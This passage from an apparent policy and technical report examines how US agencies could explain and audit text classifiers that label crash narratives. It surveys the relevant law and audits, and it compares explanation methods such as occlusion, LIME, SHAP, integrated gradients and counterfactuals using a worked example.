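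OMB published its replies to public comments on the 2024 memorandum in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It stated that the memorandum's practices supplemented existing law, including any notice that constitutional due process might require. It also rejected a uniform notice rule as impractical because government decisions vary so much. The 2025 memorandum likewise requires agencies to keep complying with other applicable law, and it creates no rights for the public. Agencies must therefore still explain individual decisions, but only where a statute or the Constitution requires it.

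In December 2025, OMB issued further guidance, memorandum M-26-04, which covers the purchase of LLMs and aims mainly to prevent ideological bias. It directs agencies to obtain documents such as the vendor's acceptable-use policy and a model card, which summarises how a model was built and tested, and a way for users to report bad outputs. These would help an agency assess an LLM before using it to code narratives, but would not explain any one label. The "principal basis" test of 2025 was still in use in October 2026, when EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) described it as the current standard.

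### Accuracy of records about individuals

Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a federal agency must keep any record it uses in making a determination about an individual as accurate, relevant, timely and complete as is reasonably necessary to assure fairness to that person. A wrong label can violate this requirement just as a wrong date of birth can, whether a person or a classifier assigned the label.

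"Reasonably necessary" allows some errors, but a low average error rate may not be enough. A federal agency that knew its classifier often confused second impacts with secondary crashes would struggle to defend using an unchecked "secondary" label against a driver. So the Act gives agencies a reason to look for patterns of error, though it does not require them to explain the classifier.

Individuals can ask to see their records and have mistakes corrected. The agency must acknowledge a request for correction within ten working days and then either amend the record or give its reason for refusing. The person can ask for an internal review, add a statement of disagreement and sue. The agency therefore has to explain why it refused to correct a label, but not how the label was originally assigned. An official could do this by reading the narrative and pointing to the sentence that supports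 the label, without knowing how the classifier worked.

The Act has large gaps. It protects only US citizens and permanent residents, and its rights of access and correction cover only records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or other identifier. Law-enforcement agencies can exempt many of their systems. Courts have generally let people use the Act to correct facts but not opinions or judgements. "Unit 2 struck Unit 1" is clearly a fact, but "careless driving" is closer to a judgement, so the labels most likely to harm someone may be the hardest to correct.

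### Transparency of published figures

The Privacy Act does little to ensure the quality of secondary-crash totals and injury statistics, because they describe groups. The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000, does more by requiring OMB to write guidelines for the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of information that federal agencies publish. The guidelines set a higher standard for "influential" statistics, meaning those with a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. Agencies must be transparent enough about the data and methods behind them for qualified outsiders to reproduce the results within an acceptable margin of error. Where privacy or trade secrets prevent this, agencies must check especially rigorously how far the results depend on their assumptions. OMB's 2025 memorandum refers agencies to its guidance under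 this Act.

If an agency keeps a copy of its encoder and its data, an outsider with access to both can reproduce its count of secondary crashes, even if nobody can explain why the model labelled a given narrative as it did. A commercial LLM may give a plausible reason for every label, but if the provider updates it without notice, a later run may produce a different count. For influential statistics, an agency would therefore be safer using the saved encoder than the LLM.

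President Trump's Executive Order 14303 of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, goes further. It calls for federal science to be reproducible, transparent and open about error and uncertainty. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, including source code where applicable, subject to legal limits and protections for personal and confidential business data. But the order exempts risk models that guide enforcement or select its targets. The FMCSA might therefore have to publish a classifier if it used it to estimate how many crashes involve fatigue and the estimate influenced national policy, but not if it used the same classifier to choose which companies to investigate, even though those companies would have more to lose.

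Neither measure gives outsiders much power to compel an explanation. Under the Information Quality Act, affected people can ask an agency to correct information, but a federal appeals court held in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) that the Act creates no legal right to accurate information. The executive order also disclaims any enforceable rights.

### The duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions, lets courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car seat belts and airbags, the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

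The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia applied this duty to a crash-risk model in *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. FMCSA* (2007). A 2005 rule from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) allowed truck drivers to drive eleven hours a day, up from ten, and to restart their weekly limit after 34 hours off duty. To show that the rule's benefits outweighed its costs, the agency relied on a model of how fatigue raises the risk of a crash.

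The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that the agency had changed how the model treated long hours at the wheel but had not revealed the new method until it issued the final rule, too late for public comment. The court agreed that this violated the Act, which requires agencies to let the public comment on the basis for a proposed rule. It also held that the agency had failed to explain critical elements of the method, including how it calculated the added risk from long hours of driving and why it did not account for the fatigue that builds up when drivers work more hours in a week. The court struck down the eleven-hour limit and the 34-hour restart and left the rest of the rule standing.

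The FMCSA restored both provisions in December 2007, with a longer defence of its model. The duty to explain required the agency to show its method but not to change its conclusion. Unlike an encoder, the model was not a black box, and experts could have followed the calculation if the agency had published it in time and justified its assumptions.

An agency that based a new regulation on a text classifier's labels would face similar questions. It would at least need to disclose its definition of the category, the source of its training labels and its error rates, and show that likely errors would not overturn its conclusion. Courts usually defer to agencies on technical matters, so they might well accept a well-tested encoder. A challenger could argue, however, that the classifier's rule for deciding which crashes involve fatigue is itself a critical element of the method, and that an agency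 cannot explain a rule it doesn't know. The 2007 decision supports requiring disclosure and reasoned justification, but it does not settle whether test results can substitute for a readable rule.

The Act also normally requires an agency that denies a written request in a proceeding to give a brief statement of its grounds. If the FMCSA denied a trucking company's request and cited only a software score, the company could argue that it had received no reason. But courts generally review only final agency action, and a label in a database is seldom final, so a company would usually have to wait until the agency used the label in a decision before challenging it in court.

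The Act does not cover state and local agencies, though many states have similar laws. The Constitution's guarantee of due process does bind these agencies. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court reviewed a Georgia law that suspended an uninsured driver's licence after a crash unless he posted security, without first considering whether he might be at fault. In this case, a child had cycled into the side of the driver's car. The Court ruled that the driver was entitled to a hearing on fault before he lost his licence. A state that relied on a classifier's label for such a suspension would have to let the driver contest what happened in the crash. To do so, he might need witnesses and a police report more than an explanation of the model.

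### DataQs and the correction of crash records

Trucking companies, drivers and others can already use the FMCSA's DataQs website to request a review of crash and inspection data that they believe are incomplete or wrong. A company might object that the system has assigned it another firm's crash, or that an inspection report lists a violation twice. Requesters can attach evidence, and the website sends each request to the office responsible for the data, usually the state agency that filed the record.

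The FMCSA uses crashes and inspections from the previous two years to decide which companies need closer attention. Employers can also buy a driver's crash and inspection history before hiring, with the driver's consent, so an error in a coded field can keep a driver from getting a job.

The Crash Preventability Determination Program comes close to reviewing a classifier's label. For certain types of crash, a company can submit the crash and its police report through DataQs and ask the FMCSA to rule that the driver could not have prevented it. Crashes in which a truck is struck in the rear are eligible, so if Unit 1 in the example narrative were a truck, its owner could use this process. If the FMCSA found the crash "not preventable", it would be left out when the company's crash measure is calculated.

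DataQs shows that people can correct a record without anyone explaining how the error arose, because the company's challenge is about the crash rather than the software. The process works best for facts that the company can document, such as which vehicle hit which, and the company must still find and prove the error. The process also relies on an independent reviewer. Trucking groups have long complained that states sometimes send a challenge back to the officer who wrote the report, and in 2025 the FMCSA proposed requiring states to offer further levels of review. Companies would have a similar complaint if a state used the same classifier to code its records and check challenges.

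DataQs would be less useful to an analyst who suspected a classifier was mislabelling thousands of records. Each request concerns a particular record, so the corrections would reveal a pattern only if somebody collected and studied them. They would also be a biased sample, since companies have little reason to report errors in their favour.

### What federal auditors ask for

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an AI accountability framework in 2021. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. Auditors use it to check who is responsible for a system, whether its data are reliable, how well it meets its goals and whether anyone tracks its results over time. The framework overlaps heavily with the one Dutch auditors use.

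GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applied the framework to a Department of Homeland Security tool that looks for personal information in reports about cyber threats, so that staff don't share it unnecessarily. The tool's task is close to that of a safety-record classifier. Of the eleven practices that GAO selected, the department had fully adopted four and partly adopted five. It had not adopted the other two, which were documenting the sources of the data used to develop the tool and assessing whether those data were reliable.

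The department has since carried out all eight of GAO's recommendations. Its staff now monitor the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time each takes, and they follow written procedures for testing and human review. GAO did not recommend that the tool explain why it flagged a particular passage.

Asking the same questions could reveal serious problems in a crash classifier. For example, most of the crashes that Kentucky officers had marked as "secondary" were not secondary. An encoder trained on those codes would learn the officers' mistakes, and an auditor could find this by asking where the training labels came from. An explanation of one label might not reveal the mistakes, because the words that led to the label could look sensible.

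GAO also checks whether agencies have accurate public inventories of their AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five had provided complete information for each. GAO told Homeland Security, among other agencies, to improve its inventory, which still had gaps when GAO looked again in early 2024.

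### Homeland Security's inventory

EconoTimes reports that by February 2026 GAO had found that the department's latest inventory contained the required information. The finding covered only whether the information was there, and GAO did not establish whether the systems were accurate or what effects they had.

A complete inventory entry can reveal little, as the one for Mobile Fortify shows. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses this app to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. The entry's answer to a question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights is that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". The inventory includes no monitoring results or error rate for the app. Another agency operates the app's matching models, and ICE reports that it doesn't own, train, test or evaluate them.

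In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (October 2026) argued that the department had failed to meet even the current administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes, they object that the entries lack the detail the public needs to assess the risks and effects of particular systems. This does not contradict GAO's finding, since an agency can fill in every field without giving a useful answer.

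Some entries became less informative over time. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the Department of Homeland Security's January inventory with its July update. Customs and Border Protection had reclassified an identity-checking tool for travellers as not high-impact, without giving a reason, and had erased its earlier answers about risk management. The department had also deleted the entry for a text classifier that sorted and summarised the public's questions to airport security staff. The tool was fairly harmless, but the deletion shows that outsiders cannot rely on the inventory to find text classifiers. For one newly classified high-impact tool, used in airport screening, the department marked the required appeal process as "not applicable".

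Most of the safeguards depend on whether a use is classed as high-impact. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* reports 238 uses in the inventory, 55 of which the department classed as high-impact. The department placed another 49 in categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact but decided they did not meet the definition. One of the 49 is ELITE, which extracts people's addresses from documents such as warrants to help ICE find them. The department argues that ELITE's output is not a principal basis for any decision because officers review and validate each lead before deciding what to do.

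OMB's memorandum partly supports this argument. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself if the decision does not actually rest on its output. But the memorandum also states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". Having a reviewer is therefore not enough, and the department also has to show that the reviewer's decision rests mainly on something other than the software's output.

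*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), by an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, makes two objections to the department's reasoning. One is that people cannot review an output without being influenced by it. Taken alone, this objection is too broad, because it would make almost any output that an official saw a principal basis for the decision, and the word "principal" would mean nothing. How strongly software influences reviewers is also an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tasks.

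Her other objection is more persuasive. She gives the example of the department's surveillance towers, which detect people near the border and alert agents. The department says a tower merely alerts agents to an object, but agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. Agents can check whether an alert was right, but nobody checks what the tower didn't flag.

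The same thing happens when analysts read only the narratives that a classifier flags. In the invented table of 1,000 crash narratives, careful analysts could remove all 100 false alarms, but they would never see the 50 missed crashes, because the classifier had made the final decision on those records.

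## Explaining an opaque classifier after it has decided

An agency can keep an opaque classifier and use separate software to explain its labels afterwards. The explanation doesn't affect the label, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't change. Feature attribution methods score each word by how much it contributed to a label. Counterfactual methods search for a small change to the text that would have changed the label. An LLM can also write reasons for its own answer.

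### The case for keeping the most accurate model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, argue that using only models that people can read sacrifices too much accuracy, especially with language. They doubt that a short set of rules or word weights could judge accurately enough even whether a sentence is favourable, because the vocabulary is large and words change each other's meaning. For example, "not" and "bad" both sound negative, but "This is not bad" is praise. A model that handles such combinations may be too complex to understand as a whole, but explaining why it labelled this one sentence positive can still be easy.

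Separating the explanation from the classifier also has practical advantages. An agency could show a driver the two or three words that mattered most in her record and give an analyst a longer list that included evidence against the label. It could adopt a better encoder without teaching staff to read a new kind of explanation. It could also compare two candidate models by explaining both in the same way, even if one used word counts and the other long lists of numbers.

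Explanations can reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a classifier that sorted internet posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out test posts correctly. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the classifier scored well on them. An agency might similarly discover that its encoder treats the word "interstate" as evidence of a secondary crash.

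Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that an explanation can help the affected person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic. Such an account might be useless anyway, because people can hold only about seven items in mind at once and the leading models of 2017 had more than ten million parameters. A counterfactual explanation, which is a short statement of what would have changed the result, also reveals less of a vendor's trade secrets than an account of the model's logic would.

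Proponents of explaining opaque models after the fact accept some limits. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one needs a simpler approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an opaque model may be unacceptable, or even illegal, where the law requires an exact explanation, and they would choose a readable model if it were just as accurate. Their case therefore holds only if the opaque model makes fewer mistakes, as fine-tuned encoders did on Kentucky's secondary crashes, and the approximation is faithful.

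### Occlusion

The simplest attribution method is occlusion. The software deletes a word, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability falls:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

Here f(x) is the classifier's probability for the full narrative x, and i is the word under test.

Suppose an encoder assigns a probability of 0.90 that the invented narrative about Unit 1 and Unit 2 describes a secondary crash. The mention of stopped traffic (A), "earlier" (B) and "collision" (C) account for the result. This table gives invented probabilities for every combination of the three, with the rest of the narrative unchanged.

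| Phrases present | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "secondary crash" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Deleting "stopped traffic" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.70, a drop of 0.20. Deleting "collision" lowers it by 0.50, and deleting "earlier" by 0.45. These drops add up to 1.15, but the three phrases together raise the probability by only 0.70, so occlusion scores are not shares of the result.

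Deletion can also damage the sentence. Without "earlier", the narrative reads "traffic stopped by an collision", and some of the drop may come from the broken grammar. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) avoids this by filling the gap with words proposed by a language model. It averages the classifier's probability over these words, giving likelier words more weight. This tests the classifier on more natural text but changes what the score means. The language model might well propose "earlier" itself, which causes no drop, so a predictable word can get a low score even if the label depends on it.

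### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", makes thousands of copies of the narrative, each with a random set of words removed, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's probability by adding up one weight for each word present, and presents these weights as the explanation.

In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues use for text, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

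Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The first part sums over the altered copies z and measures how badly g imitates the classifier. The penalty Ω(g) rules out any formula with more words than a reader can handle. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between a copy and the original, gives closer copies more weight, and σ sets how quickly that weight falls with distance.

Someone has to choose σ, and the choice can change the scores. If all eight versions in the table counted equally, the best-fitting formula would start at 0.09 and add 0.15 for "stopped traffic", 0.25 for "earlier" and 0.30 for "collision". With a very small σ, only the original and the copies with one phrase missing would matter, and the scores would be 0.20, 0.45 and 0.50, as in occlusion. Both sets of scores describe the same classifier, but the first covers a wider range of texts. A driver who received a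 bar chart of the scores could not tell which range it covered.

The equal-weight formula gives 0.79 for the full narrative (0.09 + 0.70), but the classifier gave 0.90. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier behaves too irregularly even close to the record. The software can measure the misfit, so an agency could print it beside each explanation or withhold explanations that fit badly.

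*Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) replaces the weights with an if-then rule, based on a set of words that keeps the label the same when other words change. Suppose the encoder labels a crash "secondary" whenever the probability is above 0.5. In the example, "earlier" and "collision" are enough for that label, because the probability is 0.70 without "stopped traffic" and 0.90 with it. No other pair reaches 0.5. A driver would probably find this rule easier to understand than three weights, but it holds only for variations of her own record, so the encoder may not label every narrative with those two words as a secondary crash.

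### SHAP and the Shapley calculation

SHAP, or "Shapley additive explanations", divides the rise in probability among the words so that the scores always add up. Lundberg and Lee took the method from game theory, where Shapley values share out a team's winnings among its members. The software starts with all the phrases missing and adds them back one at a time, noting how much each one raises the probability. The rise depends on which phrases are already there, so it repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. The running example has six orders:

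| Order of adding | Rise from A, "stopped traffic" | Rise from B, "earlier" | Rise from C, "collision" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A, C, B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| B, A, C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| B, C, A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| C, A, B | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Each row adds up to 0.70, the full rise from 0.20 to 0.90, so the averages do too. A general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

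score(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of phrases that leaves out phrase i, |S| is the number of phrases in the set, and n is the total number of phrases. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings of the n phrases in which exactly the phrases in S come before i.

Shapley values and occlusion differ in how they credit words that have a larger effect together. On its own, "earlier" raises the probability by 0.05 and "collision" raises it by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50. Deleting either word removes the extra 0.35, so occlusion credits the full amount to each word, while the Shapley calculation splits it equally between them. The two pairs that include "stopped traffic" each add an extra 0.05, bringing the total for the three pairs to 0.45. Occlusion counts this total twice and the Shapley calculation counts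 it once, which is why their scores sum to 1.15 and 0.70 respectively.

The difference could mislead a driver who wanted to challenge the label. If the agency told her that "earlier" contributed 0.25, she might subtract this from 0.90 and conclude that the crash would still count as secondary without that word, but the probability would fall to 0.45 and the label would change. Occlusion directly measures the effect of removing a word, while Shapley values are better for showing how much each phrase contributed to the result.

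Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties:

- the scores add up to the model's output
- a missing feature scores zero
- a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination.

LIME's 0.79 in the example breaks the requirement that scores add up to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the proof applies only after someone has fixed a value for every combination of features. For text, this requires deciding what counts as a "missing" word. Deleting a word, masking it or replacing it with likely alternatives would each produce a different table of eight probabilities and so different Shapley values. An agency that published SHAP scores would need to state which method it had used.

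An exact calculation is impractical for a whole narrative because the number of word combinations doubles with each added word. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the scores from a sample of them. It fits a linear formula as LIME does, but with weights that force the formula to match the classifier when every word is present and when none is. For a linear model with independent features, each score is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. SHAP would therefore add little to the logistic regression described earlier, whose weights people can already read.

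### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents integrated gradients, a method that uses a model's gradients instead of deleting words. Gradients measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes slightly. The method requires access to the model's parameters.

Gradients taken only at the original text can be misleading, because a very confident classifier may barely react to a small change. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 only because of that input. Their solution is to add up the gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline b to the actual input x:

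score(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For text, each word piece enters the model as a list of numbers, and the baseline sets them all to zero. The software adds the scores of these numbers to get one score for each word piece. The baseline doesn't correspond to any real sentence, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small numbers.

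The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline, so the agency can check the arithmetic. The software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path, which is usually enough to come within 5% of the correct total.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider one that outputs the smaller of two numbers, where the first rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients follows a straight path between the starting and final values. The first number is the smaller one all along that path, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley calculation gives each number half the credit, because neither can raise the output while the other is still at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues regard a preference for either answer as somewhat subjective.

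Sundararajan and colleagues originally defended integrated gradients as the only method that meets certain mathematical requirements. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides four sets of requirements that only integrated gradients meets. An agency could cite such proofs to show that its method is consistent, but not to show that a score is the one true contribution of a word.

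### Attention weights

Encoders and LLMs are both transformers, a type of network that calculates "attention" weights as it processes text. In each layer, the network computes a new list of numbers for each word piece, and the weights set how much every other piece contributes to that list. The weights take almost no extra computation to extract, so highlighting the words with the highest weights is an easy but questionable way to explain a decision.

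Attention is a weaker candidate than the other methods because its weights are not scores for the label. They are never negative, so they cannot distinguish evidence for a secondary crash from evidence against it. The standard version of BERT also has 144 sets of weights, twelve in each of twelve layers, and someone has to decide how to combine them. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that attention is only one of several routes by which a word can influence the output. Each transformer layer, for example, also carries a word's existing numbers forward directly. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) cites work arguing that the weights are insufficient without the numbers they multiply. A large weight has little effect if those numbers are close to zero.

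Leemann and colleagues also identify a problem for LIME, SHAP and other methods that give each word one score. The attention weights for a word piece always add up to one, so a layer averages the words instead of adding them up. If a text consisted only of the word "collision", repeating the word would leave the average unchanged, but a formula that adds up word scores would count it again. They prove that a simplified transformer cannot behave like such a formula, except in trivial cases, and report experiments showing the same mismatch in practical models. Their alternative gives each word two scores, one for its own effect and one for its weight when combined with other words. This should describe a transformer's behaviour better, but two scores per word are harder to explain to a driver than one.

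### What each method needs and costs

Zhang and Chen's run times from Kentucky give a rough estimate of the computing time per record. RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, classified 1,771 narratives in 8 seconds, or about 4.5 milliseconds each. The estimates in the table are based on that speed, a narrative of 35 words (the average length in the Arkansas data), and the assumption that calculating a gradient takes three times as long as a prediction.

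| Method | Access needed | Runs of the model | Time at RoBERTa's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Probabilities | 36 | 0.2 seconds |
| LIME | Probabilities | 5,000 | 23 seconds |
| Exact Shapley values | Probabilities | 34 billion | 5 years |
| Kernel SHAP | Probabilities | Chosen by the user | Depends on the sample |
| Integrated gradients | Parameters | 20–300 gradients | 0.3–4 seconds |
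| Attention weights | Internal calculations | 1 | Under 0.01 seconds |

Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 runs when they timed LIME. At these speeds, explaining all of Kentucky's roughly 150,000 crashes a year would take about seven hours with occlusion and 39 days with LIME. An agency could easily run LIME on the few records that people ask about, but to explain every record it would need a faster method or more hardware.

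LLM decisions take far longer to explain. Zhang and Chen's 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 4.7 seconds per narrative, partly because it also wrote an explanation each time. At that speed, occlusion would take nearly three minutes for one record and LIME six and a half hours.

### Models available only through an interface

Agencies can use many commercial LLMs only by sending text and receiving text back, which rules out integrated gradients. Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP still work if the service returns a probability for each label, as Jev does. Many LLMs return only a written answer, which can vary even when the prompt stays the same, so if deleting a word changes "yes" to "no", the change may be due to chance.

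*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses this with distribution-based sensitivity analysis, which compares whole sets of answers. The software replaces one word in the prompt with a near-synonym supplied by another LLM, then collects 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to the altered one. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar lists, so a change of phrasing alone counts for little.

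The software then calculates the "energy distance" between the two sets of answers:

E = 2 × (average distance between the sets) − (average distance within the first set) − (average distance within the second set)

If the replacement has no effect, answers from different sets are about as far apart as answers from the same set, and E is close to zero. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, the software shuffles all 80 answers into two random groups 500 times and reports the share of shuffles that produce an E at least as large as the observed one. It repeats the procedure for each word in the prompt and can average the results over several synonyms.

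For a yes-or-no label, an agency could count the answers. If an LLM answered "yes" 38 of 40 times for "an earlier collision" but only 22 of 40 times for "a previous collision", the difference would almost certainly not be due to chance. It would also be alarming, because the two phrases mean the same thing.

A high score in this method therefore means that the label depends on the exact wording, whereas a high score in occlusion means that it depends on the word being there at all. A good classifier should rely heavily on "earlier" but barely react when "previous" replaces it. Rauba and colleagues interpret the scores inconsistently. In a legal example, they treat high scores for important contract terms as reassuring, but in a medical example they take the absence of any significant effect as evidence of stability. The method is more useful for finding reactions to words that shouldn't matter,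 such as a person's name.

With three synonyms for each of 35 words, the method would also require 4,240 model answers to explain one record. Testing 35 words at the usual 5% threshold, with one synonym each, would be expected to flag one or two by chance. The scores also differ between models. When Rauba and colleagues ranked the words of a prompt by their influence on seven models, the correlations between models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with only 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An agency would therefore have to repeat the analysis whenever a provider changed its model.

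### Counterfactual edits

Wachter and colleagues illustrate a counterfactual explanation with a loan. The bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent her the money if she had earned £45,000. To find such statements, their software keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired result, and d(x, x′) measures how far the altered input is from the original. The software gradually increases λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues choose a distance measure that favours changing only a few features, because people find such explanations easier to follow.

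A search for counterfactuals can propose impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues tried one on a model that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam scores and race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. The search first returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 and 1, every counterfactual for a Black student changed the student's race to white, which revealed that the model's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect, because each counterfactual reveals only some of what a decision depends on.

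For text, the search has to use real words. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.5, deleting either "earlier" or "collision" changes the label, but deleting "stopped traffic" does not. The agency could report both changes, and Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several varied counterfactuals for this reason. Replacing words usually gives a more sensible result than deleting them. An officer might write "traffic stopped by a red light", and this replacement shows that the label depends on what stopped the traffic. Misspelling "collision" would also be a counterfactual if it changed the label, but it would help a developer more than a driver.

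Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied a similar idea to Michigan crash records. They changed details such as whether a driver was distracted and measured how the model's probabilities for different hazardous actions shifted. These shifts describe the model, not the causes of crashes. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about counterfactuals in general, which show what a model's output depends on but not necessarily how the world works.

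One of the three purposes that Wachter and colleagues list, getting a better result next time, is mostly irrelevant to crash labels. A loan applicant may be able to raise her income, but a driver cannot change what an officer wrote. The narrative is an official account of a past event, and rewriting it to get a different label would falsify the record.

The driver can still dispute the narrative, and a counterfactual would show her which part to dispute. If the label depends on "earlier collision", she can look for evidence of what stopped the traffic, such as dashcam video or the dispatch log. If there was no earlier collision, she can ask the agency to correct the record and run the classifier again. If the narrative is accurate but the classifier misread it, she needs someone to read the narrative and overrule the label. Wachter and colleagues note that an explanation makes little difference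 if a person decides the case afresh and ignores the software. An explanation helps more when a reviewer considers the software's result or checks the data before running the software again.

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR's right of access as covering how a system works in general, not the reasons for a particular decision, so they thought counterfactuals would more than satisfy the regulation. The CJEU's 2025 ruling on credit scores only partly supports their view, because a counterfactual alone does not describe the procedure and principles applied.

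### Stated reasons

An LLM can explain its own answer if prompted to. In the Kentucky study, Zhang and Chen had their models return an answer, a probability and a short explanation, in that order. Software can read this fixed format and store the three fields beside the crash record. In unclear cases, the explanation had to mention the uncertainty. An analyst could use this to separate "no, the traffic had stopped for a red light" from "no, the narrative does not mention why the traffic stopped", and send only the latter back to the officer.

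The order of the fields matters because an LLM generates each word based on the words before it. In the Kentucky format, the model produces the answer and the probability before the explanation, so the explanation cannot influence either of them, and the model generates it to fit the answer. If the model answered "yes" for a poor reason, it might still produce a good reason for "yes".

An agency could instead have the model write its reasons before the label. The label could then draw on the reasons, though it might not. Some models, including DeepSeek-R1 in the Kentucky study, write out their reasoning before any answer, whatever the format. This probably explains why DeepSeek-R1 took more than five times as long as a Llama model of the same size. For such a model, the short explanation in the last field is a summary written afterwards, so an agency that wanted a fuller record would also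 have to save the longer reasoning.

A third possibility is to request the reasons only when somebody asks for them, perhaps years later. This saves money, but the LLM would generate a new account from the narrative and the old label, without access to its earlier calculation, and the provider might have replaced the model by then. Saving the reasons with the label at least preserves what the original model wrote.

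Chen and colleagues caution that an LLM's reasons may sound plausible without reflecting the underlying computation. Software can check part of such an explanation if the prompt requires exact quotations from the narrative. For the running example, an LLM might return the label "yes" and the quotation "traffic stopped by an earlier collision". The software would search the narrative for those words, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and find them. If the LLM instead quoted "a queue from a previous crash", the search would fail and the agency could send the record to a reviewer. Zhang and Chen's format did not require exact quotations, but an agency could easily add a fourth field for them.

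The search catches invented evidence, but it would pass an irrelevant quotation such as "struck Unit 1 from behind", which is in the narrative but gives no reason to call the crash secondary. Running the classifier again without the quoted words is a stricter test. In the table of invented probabilities, removing "earlier" and "collision" together lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.30, so a quotation of those words would identify evidence the label depended on. If the label stayed the same after the quoted words were removed, they were not necessary for it, although other parts of the narrative might support the same label.

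## Using a classifier whose rules people can read

An agency can use a classifier that people can read, such as a keyword rule or a logistic regression on word counts, instead of having to explain an opaque one. The calculation itself is then the explanation, so it necessarily matches what the classifier did, though the classifier may still be wrong about the crash.

### Rudin's argument

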